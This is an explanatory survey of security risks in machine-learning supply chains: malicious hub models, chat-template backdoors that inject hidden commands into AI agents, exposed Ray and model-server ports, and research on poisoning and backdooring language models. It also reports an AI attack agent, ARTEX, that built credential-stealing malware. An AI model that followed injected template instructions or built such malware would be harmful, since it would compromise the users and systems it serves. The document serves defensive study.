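A hub can check files before anyone downloads them. Of the five hubs in the Milan study (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub), only Hugging Face documented any scanning. It ran four scanners: Picklescan, which looks for dangerous pickles; ClamAV, a general antivirus program; and commercial model scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a file exploiting each one, with Hugging Face's permission. For comparison, they also uploaded ordinary Keras models, some with a Lambda layer, which holds a programmer's own code.

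| Uploaded file | Scanners that objected | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras: outside function as a "layer" | Protect AI | Unsafe |
| Keras: safe mode switched off from inside | Protect AI | None, because JFrog's scan never finished |
| Keras: older format | JFrog | Unsafe |
| Skops: the two flaws in the approval step | None | Safe |
| Skops: pickle passed to the wrong loader | Protect AI and JFrog | Unsafe |
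| Keras: harmless Lambda layer | Protect AI and JFrog | Unsafe |
| Keras: no Lambda layer | None | Safe |

The two "Safe" labels on working exploits are the worst result. No scanner supported the Skops format, although Hugging Face had introduced Skops and promoted it as secure. Protect AI reported "No issue" for files it could not analyse. Picklescan flagged the disguised pickle when its file name ended in .pkl, but missed the same file when the name ended in .skops.

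Hugging Face's label shows the most severe verdict from any scanner. This rule caught the first Keras exploit, which only Protect AI recognised, but it also marked harmless models as unsafe. Such false alarms make the totals hard to interpret. By April 2025 Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A separate research project monitored the site for three months and found 91 malicious models. The two counts used different methods and periods, but many of Protect AI's findings were probably not attacks.

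Labels also affect how careful people are. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people and showed short programs for loading a model to the 53 who had loaded or shared models. With Keras's safe mode off, these respondents rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 worried that the file might run code. With safe mode on, average comfort rose to 7.8 and only 8 still worried, half of them security specialists. For PyTorch's plainly named "weights only" setting, comfort rose less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Of the 53 respondents, 39 said that scanning on a hub such as Hugging Face would make them more comfortable.

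The sample was small and came from social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Some of the extra comfort respondents felt with safe mode was justified, since it blocks one common kind of attack. But it did not stop attacks that used the three Keras flaws, and very few respondents considered that it might fail in this way.

### How attackers used model hubs in 2026

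The biggest reported case relied on users running a script, not on a flaw in any format. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). In early May someone copied the model's description almost word for word into a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script first printed fake training messages. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window, which installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change it without editing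 the repository.

The repository became the top trending model on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script. A safe file format would not have protected them, because the malware was in the script that the repository's instructions told them to run.

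In the second case, an AI agent built a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which JFrog reported on 24 November in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how it worked. The model's settings file pointed to the attacker's Python files, which ran if a user had switched on trust_remote_code, an option for models that need their own code. The same repository contained two malicious pickles, which recent versions of PyTorch block by default. The code collected passwords and keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, so the traffic would have looked like ordinary use of the hub.

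Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password. JFrog concluded from this leak, with high confidence, that the author was ARTEX, an AI attack agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later, the same account published another fake model with no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

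The third case involved chat templates. A chat template is a small script that combines the operator's instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far into the single text a language model receives. GGUF, the most common format for running language models on personal computers, stores the template in the model file. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns about programs that run the template without a sandbox, an environment that restricts what code can do. In these programs, a template can attack the computer directly, as ARTEX's first model tried to. Even in a sandbox, a template can add instructions that the user never sees.

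In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), an account called Mir2k uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program attached after the last block of weights. Software that runs GGUF files never reads that far, so loading the models did not start the program. The models' templates were harmless until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones that made each model begin every answer with a command. If a user pasted this command into Windows, it would extract the hidden program and start it.

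Three models from the other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. This is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It could do damage only if the user had given the agent permission to run commands.

Düzgün's title overstates what the scan found by calling the people who made 2,428 downloads victims. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that starts it, and people who downloaded one later still had to paste the command themselves. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that an identical copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another site for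 downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

Changing the format would solve only part of this problem. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, reports a warning from analysts at Spectrum Security about safetensors, a popular weights-only format. Safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of a file, but language models stored in it still need a chat template, and an attacker can also change the separate file that contains it.

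### Changing what a model does

The timdedid models show that someone can change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* makes the same point about GGUF files in general: a template can influence a model's answers even when the conversion is correct and the model works well. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* tested template backdoors on 18 models and four programs that run them. It argues that the backdoors are easy to find, because anyone who reads a template can see the added condition, but that few people treat templates as code that needs checking.

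Weights are harder to check. Suppose an attacker can edit the file that holds the bank's 250 decision trees. XGBoost adds up the trees' outputs and converts the sum s into a probability of fraud, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A suspicious payment with a sum of 2 gets a probability of 88 per cent, well above a threshold of 60 per cent. The attacker adds a 251st tree, which contributes −10 if the payment is for exactly €41.37 at one type of online shop and 0 otherwise. If a thief's payment meets both conditions, its sum drops from 2 to −8 and its probability of fraud to 0.03 per cent. Payments that don't meet both conditions get the same score as before.

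An expert who looked through the trees might notice the strange one, but a neural network, the type of model behind modern language systems, may have billions of weights, and a single weight usually means nothing on its own. An attacker can edit the weights directly, or train the finished model a little further so that it links a trigger to a wrong answer, and then publish the result. Backdoors can also come from examples planted in the victim's own training data. Digregorio and colleagues cite two projects, EvilModel and EvilModel 2.0, which hid entire malicious programs in a network's weights without making the network perform worse. The hidden programs did not affect the model's answers, but they show how much someone can change in a network without lowering its test scores.

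### What a test on clean inputs can show

Clean inputs are ordinary cases that nobody has designed to trigger a backdoor. Testing a model on them can reveal a damaged file, poor training or a crude change that affects many decisions. It can also give a fair estimate of how often the model will be wrong about honest customers.

Such a test is very unlikely to find the 251st tree. Suppose that one ordinary payment in a million matches the trigger, and that the bank tests the model on 100,000 payments. The chance that the test includes at least one matching payment is about 10 per cent. The test can record an error only if that payment is also a fraud, because a low fraud score is correct for a genuine payment. Only about 0.08 per cent of payments are frauds, so the chance of seeing an error caused by the backdoor is about one in 12,500. The thief does not depend on chance, because he can make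 every purchase cost €41.37.

If the bank has a copy of the approved model, comparing the two models' scores works better than counting errors, because any matching payment would expose the change. Comparing the two files' hashes works better still, because it needs no test payments. But someone who downloads a model from a stranger may have no trustworthy copy to compare it with.

The test also has to use the exact file that will run. People often compress a language model by rounding its weights so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Researchers have trained versions of three popular language models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave after conversion to the GGUF format, because the rounding brings out the hidden behaviour. A company that tested the original and then installed the compressed version would miss the misbehaviour in its tests.

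### What signing a model proves

As with a software package, a valid signature on a model shows only that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files. It does not show whether someone has planted harmful behaviour in the weights, whether the files are safe to load, or how the publisher made the model. A provenance attestation could record the training process.

How much a signature helps depends on who the attacker is. If OpenAI had signed Privacy Filter and users had known to check for OpenAI's signature, the imitation would have failed the check. Its author could still have signed it with his own key, and a user who checked only for any valid signature would have accepted it. The owner of the Mir2k account could have signed every version with a genuine signature, because that account was the real publisher. A user who had fixed the download to the 25 November version would have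 avoided the harmful template but not the program hidden in the file.

A signature also has to cover everything the computer reads. In the November attacks, the harmful parts were templates, settings, Python files and extra data after the weights, so a signature on the weights alone would have covered none of them.

Signing suits an organisation's own models best. The bank's staff could test a model, sign the exact file they tested, and set the server to refuse any other. An employee who added the 251st tree after that would change the file's hash, and the server would reject the file unless he also had the signing key. If he had added the tree before the test, his colleagues would probably have signed the altered file.

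## Attacks on the servers that train and run models

A bank can cryptographically sign its fraud-detection model so that its server rejects the file if it has been altered. But an intruder who controls the server can disable this check or change something it does not cover. Developers wrote much of the software on these servers for closed internal networks, and some of it accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it.

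### What the machines do and why many lack logins

Training a large model takes more computing power than one machine has, so organisations join many machines into a training cluster. A head node divides the work, and worker nodes each compute a part and exchange results. Once the model is trained, a model server keeps it in memory, receives input data from other programs, such as the features of a card payment, and returns the model's outputs.

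Servers that train models and servers that run them both depend on ports, which are numbered entry points where a program accepts messages over a network. A model server needs at least one port for requests, and often has others for loading models, measuring performance and passing messages between its own parts. A training cluster also has a port where developers submit programs to run. A setting controls whether a port accepts messages from the same machine only, from an internal network or from the whole internet.

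Login checks on these ports slow the computation because workers exchange messages constantly, and developers don't want to set up passwords for an experiment. The designers also assume that a firewall keeps strangers out. That assumption fails when someone opens a port to work from home or copies a ready-made configuration that opens it to every network.

Training machines also read files from outsiders, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face proved that machines that process outside datasets are targets.

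### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is an open-source program that runs Python code across a cluster of computers. Its designers assumed that the owner trusts everyone who can reach the cluster. According to Ray's *Security* page, anyone with access to the ports of its dashboard, job service or remote client can run any code on the cluster. Ray does not separate different developers' jobs, so the operator has to provide all the isolation.

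The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported the missing login as a vulnerability. It became CVE-2023-48022 in the CVE list, a public register of software flaws. Anyscale, which develops Ray, soon fixed the four other flaws reported at the time but not the missing login, which it did not consider a flaw.

In March 2024 researchers at another security firm, Oligo, disclosed that attackers were using exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. They named the campaign ShadowRay. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* attributed the break-ins to misconfigured clusters and offered a tool for checking whether a cluster's ports were open.

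A different group attacked Ray servers in 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the group submitted its programs as ordinary jobs and used Ray's own scheduler to run them on every machine in a cluster. The programs used only about 60 per cent of the processors, so that the owners' work could continue and nobody would notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden program held 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes. After GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the attackers' account on 5 November, they moved to GitHub within days.

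Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They had confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The growth is uncertain because a caption in the same article gives a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number near 20,000. The article describes mining and theft rather than altered decisions, although someone who can run any program on a cluster can also change the models it trains.

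A later flaw affected people who had kept Ray off the internet. If a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page, the page could use the browser to send commands to Ray on the same machine. The attack worked in Firefox and Safari but not in Chrome. Anyscale reports in Saglam (2026), *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, that it fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 in November 2025. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to act.

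The new protection against web pages was incomplete. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, versions of Ray up to 2.53.0 blocked browser requests to submit or change something but not requests to delete. If the dashboard was reachable, a malicious page could delete jobs or shut down the part of Ray that answers requests, making a model unavailable without the attacker running any code.

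### Message handling copied from server to server

Large model servers consist of several programs that send each other messages, often through a library called ZeroMQ. One of its Python functions turns an incoming message into a Python object using pickle, a format that can run code as it loads. This is dangerous unless messages can come only from other parts of the same server.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how this mistake spread. In 2024 Oligo's researchers found the function in Meta's Llama Stack, on a network connection that required no login. They then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular's Max Server, vLLM and SGLang, all programs for running models. Developers had copied files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both.

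Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to model servers in use. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total does not show how many model servers an attacker could have taken over.

The developers responded in different ways. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, and Modular also switched to another format. NVIDIA kept the messages but added a check that the sender holds a secret key. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete when Oligo published its findings, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in November.

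The copied use of pickle has been hard to remove from SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, announced that SGLang's module for generating images and other media still opened pickled messages from anyone who could reach it. Version 0.5.10 fixed this. CERT/CC then described the same fault in a backup feature for models spread over several machines. That connection also required no login and could be reached from other machines, but only if the operator had turned the feature on. Repairing each reported connection did not stop developers from adding another, so a rule against using pickle for network messages would probably have been more effective.

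### NVIDIA's Triton server

Triton is an open-source model server from NVIDIA that can run models from several frameworks at once. Its Python backend runs models and other code written in Python, and exchanges data with the rest of Triton through shared memory. The design relied on outsiders being unable to find or use that memory.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports that an outsider could take control of the whole server without logging in, by combining a small leak of internal information from the backend with two other flaws. Access to an ordinary request port could therefore be enough, even if the operator had closed every administration port. The flaws were more serious together than any of them looked alone, which is a reason not to postpone fixing minor leaks.

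Wiz reported flaws in the Triton inference server to NVIDIA in May 2025, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07 and published them in August. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) lists data tampering as one possible result, and Wiz warned that an intruder could manipulate a model's responses. Wiz showed that an attack was possible, but did not show that criminals had carried one out or measure how many Triton servers outsiders could reach.

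### Does a server that works as documented have a vulnerability?

Triton is meant to return a model's answers, so a stranger who runs his own code on it can do something NVIDIA never intended to allow. Ray, however, is designed to run the code that people send it. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argues that anyone who can send Ray a request already has permission to run code, so the missing login gives an attacker nothing extra. The company adds that a login might do harm if users trusted it and neglected the network around the cluster, but it promised to add one as a further layer of defence.

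The argument depends on treating access as permission. Ray could not distinguish staff who had the owner's permission from a stranger who had found an open port. The documentation included a warning, so operators who ignored it share the blame. But the number of exposed servers suggests that the warning did not work well, and the browser flaw shows that keeping Ray off the internet was not always enough. Anyscale accepted that the browser flaw was a vulnerability, and Saglam calls a token-based login an effective control against it.

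The public registers are also inconsistent. CVE-2023-48022 is still listed, with a note in GitLab's database that the vendor considers the report irrelevant. In November 2025 the security firm VulnCheck registered a second entry because Ray's new login was off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE programme rejected it within a week, ruling that it conflicted with the older entry and was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. Nearly six months later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) still rated the rejected entry 9.8 out of 10 and listed no solution.

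These labels matter because many organisations find out what to repair by scanning for CVE numbers. They may never learn of a problem that has no number. But if a problem does have one, they may look for a corrected version that doesn't exist, since operators had to fix the original Ray problem by changing their settings. Both sides agree that an exposed cluster is unsafe, and an operator should treat an open port as a fault in its own installation whether or not the problem has a CVE number.

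Software developers can prevent more exposures by requiring a login by default than by issuing a warning. According to Ray's documentation, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Under this design, a cluster without a token will not start unless the operator turns the login off. However, all machines and users of a cluster share one token that never expires, which is a weakness. Software with a default login also still needs maintenance. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* describes how the TorchServe model server requires a token by default, but PyTorch no longer plans to release security patches for TorchServe.

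### Altering the code that prepares inputs

An intruder on the bank's server could corrupt decisions without opening the model file. The intruder could edit the program that counts a card's payments over the past hour so that it always reports one payment for certain stolen cards. A thief who makes fifteen purchases in an hour would then look like a customer who has made one. The model file's hash would stay the same, and the model's score would be correct for the features it receives.

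If the bank saves only the features, rerunning the model will reproduce the wrong decision, so staff will see no sign of a problem. To find the change, they need the original payment messages and a clean copy of the counting program.

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, studied a subtler version of this attack on a model that forecasts share prices. He trained the model on 360 stocks from the S&P 500 to predict the next 20 days of prices from the previous 100. His method makes small changes to the past prices, checks how each change affects the slope of the forecast, and repeats this until the forecast rises or falls as the attacker wants. The changes could double the slope. A second network, meant to separate real price histories from altered ones, was right only 57 per cent of the time.

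Calculating such changes normally requires detailed access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. Luszczynski points out that malicious software on the victim's machine would have this access, and he proposes a sample program that makes the changes inside the library that runs the model. The stored prices and the model's weights would remain unaltered. However, his experiment measured the effect on forecasts and not on trades. A trader could also still discover the changes by comparing the prices inside the program with those from the exchange.

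### Tampering with random numbers during training

Training uses random numbers to set a network's starting weights, split the data into training and test sets, and order the training examples. Most programs get these numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

Suppose the bank trains each of its 250 trees on a random half of its past payments. An intruder could alter the selection so that it never picks frauds from a particular shop. The records in the database would be unchanged, but the model would learn nothing from those frauds.

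*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists other possible attacks from earlier research. Changing the order of examples can slow training, reduce accuracy or plant a backdoor. Bad starting weights can stop a network from learning, because parts that start out identical receive identical corrections. By tampering with random noise, an attacker can also make a fragile model appear to pass a safety test called randomized smoothing. The test adds random noise to an input many times and uses the model's answers to calculate how much change the model can withstand.

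An attacker can sometimes predict the random numbers without breaking in. Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras used a fixed piece of text as its default seed, and that part of TensorFlow Privacy, a library for protecting personal data in training, took its seed from the system's clock. If the clock counts in millionths of a second and an attacker knows the starting time to within a ten-second window, there are only ten million possible seeds. A computer can try them all, then subtract the noise that was supposed to hide people's data. This attack exposes private data. To corrupt the model, an attacker would have to be able to change the seed, the generator or the code that uses it.

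The researchers found no framework that ran a full set of statistical tests on its random number generator. Many checked that the same seed produced the same numbers, but a tampered generator can pass that check too. Statistical tests would catch clumsy tampering, such as numbers that are too often small. They might miss an attacker who tries thousands of seeds and keeps the one that gives the order he wants, since that sequence would look as random as any other. A better check would be to retrain the model with a seed the attacker could not choose and compare the two models, but this would take a lot of computation.

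### Changing weights in memory

Checking a model file's signature protects the weights only until the server loads them. An intruder with full control of the server can then change the copy in memory, and a restart will reload the clean file and remove the evidence. Operators can regularly send the live model fixed test cases and compare its answers with those of the approved version. Like any test on ordinary inputs, this would detect broad damage but probably miss a backdoor.

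An attacker may not need control of a server to change data in its memory. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge. A Rowhammer attack reads the same rows of memory repeatedly and very rapidly, which can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that the attack also works on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. It produced eight bit flips across four memory banks on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory.

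Flipping a single bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. One flip can do this much damage because the common 16-bit format for storing weights uses five bits for an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. That weight is then so large that the others have little effect on the calculation.

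The attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, which can happen where customers share rented hardware, and can get the victim's weights into the few places where bits flip. The researchers saw no flips on the two other NVIDIA processors they tested, an A100 and an RTX 3080. An operator would also soon notice the damage, because the model gets almost everything wrong. NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair single flips. On the A6000, ECC reduces the available memory by about 6 per cent and can slow models by up to 10 per cent, which gives operators a reason to leave it off.

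## Corrupting the data a model learns from

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data so that training produces a bad model. The attacker may not need access to the model's files or servers, because many models learn from material that strangers supply, such as web pages, comments and clicks on a "not spam" button.

### Three goals

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. A simple method is label flipping, such as marking frauds as "genuine" and honest payments as "fraud" in a bank's records. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage by training pairs of language models that differed only in that a share ε of one model's training text was corrupt. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity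 of 20 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. On clean text, the corrupted model's perplexity was higher by a fraction of roughly C × εᵃ, where C and a are numbers fitted to the results, so the harm shrinks as the poisoned share shrinks.

Other attackers want a targeted error, which is a wrong answer on one particular input. For example, they may want a filter to wrongly block a certain photograph. A third group wants a backdoor that responds to a trigger they choose, and the developer's own training program inserts it.

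All large datasets also contain ordinary bad data, such as typing errors and wrong labels. Random errors largely cancel out, while poisoned examples all bias the model in the same direction. If a bank mislabels 1,000 frauds as legitimate and they are spread over thousands of shops, the mistakes have little effect on its model. If all 1,000 are at one shop, whether through an attack or by accident, the model may learn that the shop is safe.

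### Two routes into web-scale datasets

In hundreds of earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and examined the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, identified two ways an attacker could insert examples into one.

The first attack affects large image datasets. Storage costs and copyright often prevent the makers of these datasets from distributing the pictures, so they publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can then send a different picture, still paired with the old caption, to everyone who downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maker and the later user see different content at the same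 address.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each dataset the researchers studied, or about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. An attacker may need far fewer. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, in their own copy of the dataset. The domains hosting those images were for sale for $1,000 altogether. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted picture in 60 per cent of trials. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

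The researchers also bought some expired domains and counted the requests that arrived. Over six months they saw more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

The second route, frontrunning, exploits Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that the English Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so if it reached an article nine hours into one snapshot, it would reach it about nine hours into the next. An attacker could edit the page shortly before the program arrived, and the snapshot would keep the false text even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later.

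Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the copying time to within about 30 minutes. They used records of how long past vandalism had lasted to estimate that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest 25.3 per cent. They did not edit any articles themselves, and they accept that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale.

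Six of the image datasets now come with hashes of the pictures, and the most popular download program can check them. But three large datasets that were released after the first version of the study had no such hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots.

Wikipedia is also a very small part of the text that language models now learn from. It supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection, while 97 per cent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested public comment sections as a way to corrupt the text from Common Crawl. To avoid spamming real websites, they replaced comments in saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the programs that prepare text for Dolma 3.

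They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

An attacker who tried 10,000 pages would get about 13 into the training data. The true number may well be lower, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, and many sites require a login or delete spam. The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the crawler does not save their text.

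### Does a larger dataset protect a model?

The largest models learn from far more text than any attacker could write. A common argument for their safety was:

1. To change a model, an attacker must control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent.
2. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore grows with the dataset.
3. An attacker's resources do not grow with the dataset, so models trained on more data are safer.

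In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the second step in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models read about 20 tokens per weight. (Tokens here are the short pieces of text that a language model reads, unlike the login tokens in earlier sections.) The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, read about 10 or 40 tokens per weight. The largest models read 260 billion tokens.

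The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each began with a passage from an ordinary document, followed by a fixed string of characters (the trigger) and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly degraded.

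The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, yet attacking them took no more poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models, and 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion used to train a model with 600 million weights. If the attack had needed 0.1 per cent of the data, as in the old argument, poisoning the largest models would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

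A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counter what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which developers train a finished model further on chosen examples. They taught a model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed.

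Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned the other names they tried.

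They explain this with a small regression model. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is a × task + b × trigger, where "task" is 1 for a request for numbers and "trigger" is 1 if the name Michael appears. Every poisoned example has both, so any a and b that sum to 1 fit the data, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The model then behaves normally when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists have the task but no trigger and no German, so a must be 0 and b must be 1, which means the name alone is enough to make the model answer in German.

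The numbers experiment relies on an odd effect that occurs only when the same original model writes the lists and learns from them. Clarke and colleagues also saw a similar pattern in a small image classifier, where this condition does not apply. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. The effect was smaller in a test of harmful behaviour, where adding clean data raised the rate of bad answers when the trigger was present from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

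### How far the 250-document result reaches

Writing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor can make a model do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the result but notes that it doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and did not give them the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

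Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that program at any time. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software repair, and stated as fact the rule the models were meant to learn.

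The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file location containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which a victim might type in an ordinary request. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once:

| Weights in the model | Success with the company name | Success with the rare string |
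|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If every task were equally vulnerable, an 8 per cent chance of success per attempt would give a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Even a chance that low is a serious risk for an agent that handles many requests, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

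Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the attack's success rate with the company name was 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, 91.3 per cent after training on people's preferences and 92.7 per cent after practice on real tasks. Souly and colleagues had tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German at a trigger. When they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, that backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to say why.

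The number of documents mattered much more for the agent than for gibberish. Hu and colleagues' 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, success with the rare string fell from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent, with one run at each level. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. A more complicated backdoor therefore seems to need far more poison, at least if it has to survive later training. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their study does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

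Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size. They planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in the training data of models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights. Later training left about 40 per cent of the bias in the smallest model but under 15 per cent in one with 709 million weights. This poison had no trigger, so it affected ordinary answers. Later training may correct that kind of bias more easily than a response to a string that clean examples never contain.

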